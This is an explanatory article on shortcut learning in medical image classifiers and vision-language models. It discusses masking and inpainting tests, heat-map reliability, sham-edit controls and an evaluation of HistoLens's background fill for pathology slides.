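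The team then tested the networks on whole images from other datasets, using 22,004 NIH X-rays and 18,000 eye photographs from a glaucoma screening challenge. The table gives the average AUC. Atelectasis is the partial collapse of lung tissue.

| Visible in training | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Fluid | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except a box around the region | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
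| All except the exact region | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Whole image | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Only a box around the region | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Only the exact region | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The low scores in the first two rows don't prove that those networks had learned a shortcut, because the networks trained on exact cut-outs of the lungs did about as badly, and the lungs are not a shortcut. *CheXmask* also has lung masks for the NIH images, so one could mask the test X-rays to match each network's training and see which low scores improve.

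Even the whole-image networks did poorly here. Their AUC for fluid was 0.72, compared with at least 0.85 on PadChest, and they were barely better than guessing for pneumothorax.

### Success without the region

A model that still performs well when the region of interest is removed hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut. The rest of the image may contain real signs of disease, as the area outside the optic disc seems to in glaucoma, or the mask itself may reveal the label.

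Removing a region tests what a model can use, which may differ from what it normally uses. The score of 0.86 with the lungs hidden shows that the surroundings are enough for the whole-image network to detect fluid in most patients, but the network may still use the lungs when they are visible. For enlarged hearts, heat maps by Sourget and colleagues showed the network using a pacemaker in one image and the heart itself in another.

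Suppose a network classifies an X-ray as abnormal if it detects either a collapsed lung or a drain. If a patient has both, hiding one doesn't change the result because the other is still visible, so neither seems to matter. Now suppose the network classifies an X-ray as abnormal only if it detects both. Hiding either one reverses the result, so each seems to be the whole basis for it. Hiding the lung alone, the drain alone, and then both together distinguishes the two networks, but most published tests hide only one region.

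### Failure without the region

A model that fails when a region is removed could still depend on a shortcut inside that region. For example, removing the lung also removes the inner end of a chest drain, and removing a tumour also removes the colour of the tissue stain there. When the region is hidden by a fill, the model may also fail because of the fill rather than the missing content.

A model may fail a retraining test only because it had too little training data. With the optic disc hidden, Sourget and colleagues' glaucoma networks did badly, but Hemelings and colleagues' networks, trained on ten times as many photographs, did well.

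Some shortcuts have no particular location. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although doctors generally can't identify the features that reveal it. If most of the Alzheimer's patients in a training set were women, a network could use signs of sex to predict the disease. Those signs might be spread over the whole brain, in which case blacking out one region at a time would leave them mostly intact.

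In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check whether a network relies on a suspected attribute, such as sex. Alongside the network they want to check, they train one for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex and another to recognise sex. They divide each network's heat maps into regions, rank the regions by importance in every test image and take each region's median rank. If the suspect network's ranking is closer to the sex classifier's than the balanced network's is, the suspect network has probably learned to use sex. In tests on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations between rankings reflected how strongly sex and the label went together in the training data, and could distinguish localised shortcuts from diffuse ones. The method depends on heat maps. It also requires labels for the suspected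 attribute, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

### The right place and the wrong feature

A heat map can correctly show which part of an image a network uses and still mislead people about what the network has learned. The maps for the glaucoma networks highlighted the optic disc, which a doctor would also examine. But the networks' scores changed with the size of the visible disc, so they may have been measuring the disc's size rather than the hollow at its centre. The maps also highlighted the edges of the photographs. The dataset came from three cameras, which differ in how they crop the edges and whether they print text there.

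*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, published in November 2026, tests whether a plausible heat map makes a diagnosis more likely to be right. Its two networks, one convolutional and one a vision transformer, trained on NIH X-rays. Each then made 303,768 decisions about X-rays from the NIH, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. The measure of plausibility is

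E = share of the heat map inside the chest / share of the image inside the chest

If 90% of the heat falls on a chest that fills 60% of the image, E is 1.5. A heat map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1.

Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and the site, but E was not a useful warning sign. For the convolutional network, E was typically about 1.6 whether the finding was right or wrong. E's AUC for ranking correct findings above wrong ones was 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence did better at all three sites, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.69.

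Adding E to an error detector based on confidence improved its AUC by less than 0.011 for either network at any site, and made it worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi. At the NIH, findings with more concentrated heat maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at a given level of confidence. The detector learned to rate such findings as more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. Much of this reversal probably came from a different mix of diseases, but a hospital wouldn't know its mix of errors in advance.

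Part of the explanation is mathematical. In a convolutional network of this type, a common kind of heat map is a rearrangement of the score it is supposed to explain:

sum of the heat map over all positions = number of positions × (score − a constant)

Strong but mistaken evidence for pneumonia raises both the score and the heat map values, and it usually lies in the chest, as correct evidence does. The transformer has no mathematical identity linking its score to its heat map, yet its results were similar, so that identity can't be the only reason.

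E is also lenient because the region includes the lungs, the heart and a margin around them. A network that relies only on the inner end of a chest drain would therefore get a high value. A tighter region might better separate right predictions from wrong ones, but earlier work with boxes around the disease itself gives little reason to expect this.

### Correcting attention

In earlier work, Viviano and colleagues initially expected heat maps to show why a network does badly on new data. If they did, training a network to ignore the background should improve both its heat maps and its accuracy.

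They compared five ways of doing this with ordinary training. The simplest is to train on images with shuffled background pixels and then test on normal ones. ActDiff, as described earlier, penalises a network if shuffling the background changes its internal features. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell from those features whether the background was shuffled, while the first network learns to prevent this. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues discourages sensitivity to background pixels. GradMask does so too, but looks only at the gap between the scores for the two classes, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁:

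loss = classification error + λ · ‖(1 − m) · ∂|ŷ₀ − ŷ₁| / ∂x‖

Here m is 1 inside the region of interest and 0 outside, so only the background contributes to the penalty.

In the first task, which was artificial, networks had to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. In the training images, a small box in a bottom corner indicated the answer. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary network scored an AUC of 0, meaning that it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross images in the wrong order. All five methods reduced the reliance on the box, and networks with better heat maps tended to do better.

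The other two tasks used real X-rays. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the diseased training images came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH, and the test set reversed these proportions. The region of interest was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. For pneumonia, the beam passed through the patient in one direction in 90% of the diseased training images, and the test set reversed this proportion. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the pneumonia.

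The table gives the AUC with and without such a misleading link in the data. It also shows how much the heat maps overlapped with the region of interest when the link was present, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Heart: AUC, link | Heart: overlap | Heart: AUC, no link | Pneumonia: AUC, link | Pneumonia: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
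| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its heat maps moved further from the pneumonia. GradMask had some of the best heat maps but did no better than guessing. For enlarged hearts, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the heat maps. But the networks trained on shuffled backgrounds had the highest average AUC, and their heat maps put even more weight on the patients' shoulders than those of ordinary networks. Across all the training runs on X-rays, the overlap between the heat maps and the relevant region didn't predict the AUC.

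One reason may be that the shortcut extended beyond the background. The beam's direction changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the part inside the pneumonia box, so a network restricted to that box could still have used the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues also point out that a filter learned from tissue inside the region can respond to similar patterns outside it. That would explain how a network trained without a usable background could appear to rely on shoulders.

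The heat maps may also have been wrong about what the networks used. If so, true reliance on the region might predict accuracy well, but someone who has only the heat maps still couldn't use them to predict accuracy well.

The datasets were small with extreme shifts, and some methods' results varied a lot between runs. The validation images had the same reversed link as the test images, so the team could tune each method on counterexamples that a hospital might not have. Without a misleading link, the methods mostly made no difference or hurt performance.

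### Cues that spread inside the network

Heat maps may also mislead because information moves as a network processes an image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, published in November 2026, traced this movement in Waterbirds and in UrbanCars, a set of car pictures where both the setting and a nearby object serve as shortcuts. They ran each network on an original image and on a copy without the cue, such as the same bird with its background removed or replaced. Then they went through the layers one at a time. At each layer, they took the internal values at the cue's location from the second run, put them into the first and let the network finish. The effect is

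W = (original score − score after the swap) / (original score − score without the cue)

Suppose removing the background lowers the score for "waterbird" from 5 to 1, and the swap lowers it to 2. Then W is (5 − 2) / (5 − 1) = 0.75, which means the swap has undone three quarters of the background's influence.

W was high in the early layers and then fell sharply. In 86% to 93% of cases, swapping the values at the cue's location eventually stopped having much effect, typically about 60% of the way through the network. By then the information had spread to other locations, a process that usually began before W fell.

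The paper's subtitle states that classifiers keep using cues after their removal, meaning removal from the middle of the network. If an edit removes the background from the pixels without leaving traces, the background can't affect the prediction. The finding fits the failure of late masking on collapsed lungs. It also means that a heat map based on the last layers can highlight the bird when the evidence there originally came from the water.

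A typical vision transformer bases its prediction on one extra token that belongs to no part of the image, and Wang and Lu never replace that token. By the last layer, swapping the image patches can't change the prediction, so W has to fall at some point. How early it falls, and the fact that this differs between images, are more informative.

They also used the pattern to correct networks. For each image, a small additional network selects a layer before the collapse and rebuilds the values at the cue's location. Averaged over two types of network, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.8%, compared with 91.4% when they always used the same layer and 85.7% when they edited the cue out of the input. As the last figure illustrates, editing an image can cause errors of its own. The method needs a mask of the shortcut for every new image, so someone has to know what the shortcut is.

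### Sham edits and other controls

A hiding test needs a control for the effects of editing. Drug trials compare a treatment with a placebo, and the equivalent here is a *sham edit*, which applies the same tool to an area of the same size and shape that shouldn't matter. The part of the change that belongs to the region is then

(original − region removed) − (original − sham edit) = sham edit − region removed

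where each term is the model's score. If a model gives an X-ray a score of 0.90, which falls to 0.55 without the drain and to 0.80 after a sham edit, then 0.10 of the drop comes from editing as such and 0.25 from the drain.

It is hard to find a region to erase for comparison that doesn't affect the model's prediction. If a hospital's marker is in one corner, the opposite corner is a natural choice. If a drain is on one side, one could erase a drain-shaped strip from the other lung, but a network may compare the two lungs, so averaging over several regions would be safer.

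Nauta and colleagues included an approximate control by painting random areas onto images of moles. This lowered the first network's accuracy on cancers by only about three points, whereas painting over the coloured patches lowered its accuracy on benign moles by 21 points. The two figures come from different kinds of mole, but side effects of the painting probably explain little of the larger drop. Weng and colleagues used a different control for their pacemaker edits, a classifier that was not expected to rely on pacemakers.

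A sham edit can miss flaws specific to how an inpainting model fills the region itself. The model might replace every drain with unusually clear lung, for example. Repeating the test with a second inpainting model helps if the two work differently. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) removed objects one at a time from 307 everyday photographs and measured how much the descriptions by people and by 19 vision-language models changed. The models were more sensitive than people to the removal of large objects. This difference remained when the team redid all 1,306 edits with an older inpainting network of another type.

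Wen and colleagues also had people check that each object was gone, and they measured changes outside the masks. Generative editors often alter more than the target, sometimes correctly. When one of them removed a television, it also removed the pink glow on the wall behind it. Object size correlated only weakly with the changes outside the masks (−0.17), and those changes couldn't explain why the models differed from people. The study had no sham edits, in which an editor repaints an area without removing anything, so it doesn't show how much repainting alone changes a description.

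The same test should then be run on images from another hospital. If hiding the background lowers the AUC at the first hospital but not at the second, the model was probably using a background feature specific to the first. The result can depend on whether the test measures rankings or yes-or-no decisions. In the saliency study, the convolutional network detected 42% of oedema cases at the NIH and less than 1% at Stanford with the same cut-off, even though its AUC at Stanford was 0.83. Hiding the lungs completely could leave the number of detected cases at Stanford almost unchanged, because the network was already missing nearly all of them.

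## Region-of-interest inpainting in a pathology vision-language model

Most of the models discussed so far give scores for a fixed list of diagnoses, whereas a vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about an image in words. Its image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and its language model produces the answer from those numbers and the written question.

VLMs can use background shortcuts too. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers asked a VLM to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The concept "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and ECG leads, was among those that most influenced its answers.

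A hospital that notices such a problem often can't retrain the model, which rules out reweighting. Retraining takes labelled images, expensive hardware and access to the model's weights, and companies offer many of the strongest models only over the internet. The hospital can still change the question or the image. Telling the model to ignore the background is easy, but it worked only moderately well on Waterbirds. Editing the image removes the background whether or not the model follows instructions, but the model probably never saw such images in training.

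### How HistoLens edits a slide

HistoLens, released in October 2025, does this for pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. It works in four steps:

1. A pathologist types a question about an image of a tissue slide. A small language model, Llama 3, rewrites it as a detailed prompt with a template for the answer.
2. If the user switches on "ROI In-painting", the program finds the main piece of tissue, calculates its average colour and paints everything else in that colour.
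3. MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM from Google, fills in the template. The entries include the percentage of stained cells and the strength of the stain.
4. The user picks an entry and gets a heat map of the areas that influenced it.

In the general editing formula, the fill f is the average over the tissue pixels:

f = Σᵢ mᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ

Despite the name, this is a flat fill.

Sandeep and colleagues tested the system on 60 images, 20 for each of three stains. Ki-67 marks dividing cells. Doctors use BRAF to help choose drugs for melanoma and other cancers, and PD-L1 to help decide who should get immunotherapy. The system's answers agreed with the experts' 86.7% of the time, and inpainting improved "focus consistency" by 21%.

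Neither number shows that the fill improved the answers. The agreement figure comes with no comparison between filled and unfilled images. If it means 52 of the 60 images, its 95% interval runs from about 76% to 93%, so even a fairly large effect of the fill could be hard to detect. The paper doesn't define focus consistency or give its value before and after the fill. It also doesn't compare the average-colour fill with other kinds of masking or with reweighting.

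### Why a clean heat map proves little

Focus consistency presumably describes the heat maps. Suppose it is the share of the heat that falls on tissue, and that painting over a pen mark raises this share from 70% to 85%, a relative improvement of 21%. The blank area left behind has no detail for the model to respond to, so we would expect less heat there even if the model processed the tissue exactly as before and gave the same answer.

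A heat map that highlights the tissue also doesn't show that the model has understood it. In the paper's example, the model correctly places a PD-L1 stain in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell around the nucleus, and the heat map highlights the cytoplasm. But on some other PD-L1 slides, the model confused staining in the nucleus with staining in the cytoplasm. The nucleus and cytoplasm are so close together that a coarse heat map might look much the same either way.

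Some answers may come from the prompt rather than the image. In another example, the user writes that the slide has a PD-L1 stain and shows brain tissue. Llama 3, which never receives the image, puts "PDL1" into the answer template and adds that tumour cells may be lightly stained. MedGemma then reports a PD-L1 stain and a low percentage of stained tumour cells. This report may well be correct, but we can't tell from the example how much of it came from the slide.

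### Problems with the fill itself

The average colour depends on the quantity the pathologist wants to measure. Stains of this kind usually turn positive cells brown and leave the others pale blue. Suppose brown areas have RGB values of (140, 90, 50) and pale areas (200, 200, 220). If 10% of the tissue is brown, the fill is (194, 189, 203), a light greyish lilac. If 60% is brown, the fill is (164, 134, 118), which is brown.

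A heavily stained slide therefore gets a brown background. MedGemma didn't train on these images, so it hasn't learned to use the background colour as a shortcut, but it could mistake the background for stained tissue. The colour would also be an obvious shortcut for any model later trained on the filled images. The colour of clean glass would be safer, because it is the same for every slide and is what normally surrounds the tissue.

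The fill also relies on finding the tissue correctly. Jain, Buzzanca and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models as Zero-Annotation Oracles in Histopathology*, call separating tissue from background the critical first step in computational pathology. A detector is more likely to miss pale, unstained tissue than brown tissue, because the pale tissue looks more like glass. Painting over it would remove mostly negative cells and make the percentage of stained cells look too high. A biopsy can also consist of several fragments, and a program that looks for the main piece might erase the others.

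### Whether the answers depend on the image

Before asking whether a VLM looks at the right part of an image, one can check whether its answers depend on the image at all. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, kept each question the same and compared five conditions:

- the real image
- a blank grey image
- the real image cut into patches and shuffled
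- no image
- a similar-looking image that belongs to a question with a different answer

The evaluation used 100 questions from each of four medical collections, including PathVQA, which covers pathology. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three versions of it with extra training. The table gives average accuracy for the first four conditions.

| Model | Real | Blank | Shuffled | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
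| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Extra training on medical text | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Extra training on medical images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

The version with extra training on medical images lost only four points when it was given no image, so training on images evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on them.

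Zafar and colleagues propose CORAL, a method that trains the model by rewarding it for correct answers and for changing its answer when a mismatched image replaces the real one. CORAL had the highest accuracy on real images, although some of its training data came from the same collections as the test data. But it gave the same answer to the real and the shuffled image 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original model.

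The fifth condition, swapping in a similar image, produced the most striking result. In a larger test without CORAL, the swap lowered scores by at most 6.5 points on medical questions and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. This probably overstates the difference. The replacement image's own question had a different answer, but the original answer could still have been correct for the question the model received. Some image pairs in the pools the team built for training also had the maximum similarity of 1.00, so a few "mismatched" images may have been copies of the originals.

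According to *NeuroQA* (2026), a method that never receives the image can answer 63.3% of PathVQA's yes-or-no pathology questions correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. An agreement rate such as the one for HistoLens is therefore hard to interpret unless the score for the same prompts with no image is also known.

*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the HistoLens claim. It used slides from breast cancer patients and asked 17 models whether cancer had spread to a lymph node. Each model answered with a blank image, with the whole slide, and with only the area that experts had marked as cancer. If the rest of the slide were distracting the models, showing only the marked area should have helped, but most models gave identical answers in all three conditions. Removing the background can't fix the main problem with those models,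 which is that their answers don't depend on the slide. MedGemma-4B may do better on the HistoLens images, but we can't tell from the published results.

### X-rays with the evidence hidden

In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) hid the evidence instead of the background to test eight VLMs that write reports on chest X-rays. They used two datasets in which boxes mark each finding, and looked for two kinds of failure. In a *direct shortcut*, the model still reports a finding after the area inside its box is hidden. In a *contextual shortcut*, the model stops reporting a finding when other diseases in the image are hidden, though the finding itself is still visible.

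Shortcut behaviour varied a lot between models and between collections, and the models with the best reports weren't always the ones that relied most on the right areas. "Shortcut" may be too strong a word for the second kind of failure, though, because fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart can both result from heart failure. A doctor who could no longer see one might also become less sure of the other.

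Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) added the controls that such a test needs in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked yes-or-no questions about 452 cases in which the finding was present and a radiologist had marked it. They blacked out the marked box, then made two separate sham edits, blacking out a box of the same size first in a corner and then in a matching position, usually on the other side of the chest.

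In a separate test, the researchers replaced the whole X-ray with one from another patient, for whom the correct answer to the question was either the same or the opposite. The table shows how many of each system's originally correct answers changed. For comparison, the researchers used RAD-DINO, an image-only model, with a simple classifier.

| System | Marked box hidden | Corner box hidden | Matching box hidden | Patient with same answer | Patient with opposite answer |
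|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 17.7% | 59.5% |

MedGemma-1.5-4B is a newer version of the model in HistoLens. Hiding the evidence changed a third of its correct answers, but hiding a matching area changed 15% of them, so nearly half of the effect may come from masking itself. The matching area isn't a perfect control, since disease can affect both lungs.

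RAD-DINO's results show why a hiding test can mislead. It was the most accurate of the four models at judging whether a finding was present, and it responded most to an X-ray from a patient with the opposite answer, yet hiding the marked box changed only 6% of its answers. It must have used information from elsewhere in the X-ray, though not necessarily a shortcut. The radiologist had sometimes marked several boxes and the mask covered only one, but even when there was a single box, hiding it changed only 7.4% of answers.

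Three other VLM and language-model results show that a high score can mean little. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. A text-only version of MedGemma, given no X-rays, got 91.8% of the questions about marked findings right because the correct answer was always "yes". On the full set of 2,548 questions, it scored 55.3% and beat two of the systems that received the image.

### Erasing arrows and circles

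*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested inpainting on the input images of already trained VLMs. Images in medical exams often have arrows or circles that point to the abnormality, which can make a question easier than intended. The team found 856 images whose marks gave away the location but weren't essential to the question. They tried to erase the marks from 370 of them by repainting a small area and pasting it back into the original. After checks for leftover traces and changes to the anatomy, 200 pairs of original and edited images remained. Experts reviewed 46 of the edits and accepted 45.

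Each model answered every question ten times with the mark and ten times without it. Erasing the marks lowered accuracy by 3.75 points for Qwen3.5-35B and by 3.55 for GPT-5.4-mini, but by only 0.05 for MedGemma-27B and for the full GPT-5.4. A drop doesn't prove that a model was using the mark as a shortcut, because an arrow also helps a doctor find a small lesion. Without sham edits, we also can't tell how much of a drop came from the repainting.

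The team also had GPT-5.4 check whether the models' written explanations used the marks. Explanations from the two MedGemma models did so in 41% of cases. Yet the two models' average accuracy rose by 0.2 points after the marks were removed, so a model can mention a mark without relying on it.

Wang and colleagues decided against erasing medical devices because removing a tube or an implant can change the medical content of an image. They found nine questions in which a device clearly gave away the answer, and recommend leaving such questions out.

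Clues in the wording, which editing the image can't remove, were a bigger problem than arrows on the images. Across 13 model configurations, average accuracy was 62.6% with the image, question and answer options, and 54.0% with only the question and options. Guessing would have scored about 22%.

### Cropping to a perfect box

Removing the surroundings can also make answers worse. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a common method in which a model first finds the relevant area and then answers from a crop of it. For 589 questions about organs, abnormalities, positions and sizes, they ruled out errors in the first step by cropping the images to boxes that experts had drawn around the organs. The table gives accuracy on the questions with short answers, such as "yes" or "left". The last column uses unrounded figures.

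| Model | Whole image | Perfect crop | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8% | 66.8% | −18.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.3% | 66.8% | −11.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 72.7% | 64.3% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.9% | 59.9% | −0.9 |

All four models also did worse on questions that needed longer answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to missing context. For example, a crop of one lung may not show which side of the body it came from, and a crop of the liver doesn't show the liver's size relative to neighbouring organs.

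They acknowledge that the smaller field of view and the unfamiliar look of a cropped image could also be causes. To separate these from missing context, they suggest keeping the box fixed while varying how much of the surroundings is visible, and comparing the result with a crop of the same size at a random position. They scored the answers with an automatic word-matching program that nobody had checked against human judgement.

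A flat fill changes the image less than a crop because it keeps the tissue at the same position and scale. HistoLens also keeps the whole piece of tissue and removes mostly glass, dust and pen marks, so it should do less harm than cropping an X-ray to one organ. Using it to keep only the tumour would be riskier, because the immune cells around a tumour can matter for PD-L1. In either case, the cropping result means we can't assume a correct region of interest is enough, so we have to measure accuracy with and without the edit.

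In the same study, MedGemma-4B was worse at drawing a box around an organ than a baseline that always drew the box in the centre of the image, which is a reason not to let the VLM choose the region. MedGemma-4B's boxes had an average overlap of 0.05 with the correct ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the baseline scored 0.10. HistoLens avoids this problem by detecting the tissue in a separate step.

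### An experiment to test the fill

HistoLens claims that the background was distorting the model's answers and that the fill makes the model rely more on the tissue. A proper test of both claims would use slides from at least two hospitals, scored by pathologists who hadn't seen the model's answers. The model would then receive several versions of each slide with the same prompt, which would contain no hints about the result.

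| Version of the slide | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Original, saved again in the same format as the edits | The starting point, with equal image compression |
| Average-colour fill | The HistoLens edit |
| Glass-coloured fill | The same removal with a familiar background |
| Black fill | Whether the choice of colour matters |
| Background from a slide with a different score | Whether the original background affects the answer |
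| Tissue hidden behind a fixed shape | Whether the background alone predicts the score |
| Blank image | What the model can answer from the prompt |

Backgrounds are unusually easy to swap in pathology slides, because tissue on glass separates from its surroundings almost as cleanly as a heart ultrasound does. One could also draw pen marks on some slides before inpainting the background. If the marks still change the model's answers, the segmentation step has probably mistaken some of the ink for tissue.

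To measure reliance on the tissue, one can use real slides, as Zhang and colleagues do. They pair slides from different patients with the same type of cancer and the same hospital, where a finding is present in one slide and absent in the other. For HistoLens, the pairs would have the same stain but different scores. Following Lotfinia and colleagues, one would also swap in slides with the same score and calculate

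reliance on tissue = share of answers changed by a slide with a different score − share changed by a slide with the same score

For MedGemma-1.5-4B on chest X-rays, the difference was 53.5 − 23.9 = 29.6 points. The test would calculate this difference once with the original backgrounds and once with the fill. Unlike a heat map, it can't improve just because the background is blank. A further check would replace stained cells with realistic unstained tissue, which should lower the reported percentage. *IBO* (2024) proposes inpainting to hide parts of tissue images this way.

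The test needs more than 60 images. Suppose the fill corrects 12% of the answers and spoils 5%. With 60 images, that is about seven corrected and three spoiled, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require around 270 images.

The fill should also be compared with alternatives, such as instructing the model to ignore the background or reweighting, which is possible here because MedGemma's weights are public. A team could fit a small classifier to the features from the model's image encoder and give more weight to rare combinations, such as heavily stained slides without pen marks. This would require labelled slides, but a hospital would need those anyway to test the fill.

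The fill would pass if it made the model agree more with the pathologists and rely more on the tissue, including on slides from a hospital whose data wasn't used to choose the settings. If swapping the backgrounds barely changed the model's answers before the fill, the model had no important background shortcut to remove, and a cleaner heat map would make no practical difference.
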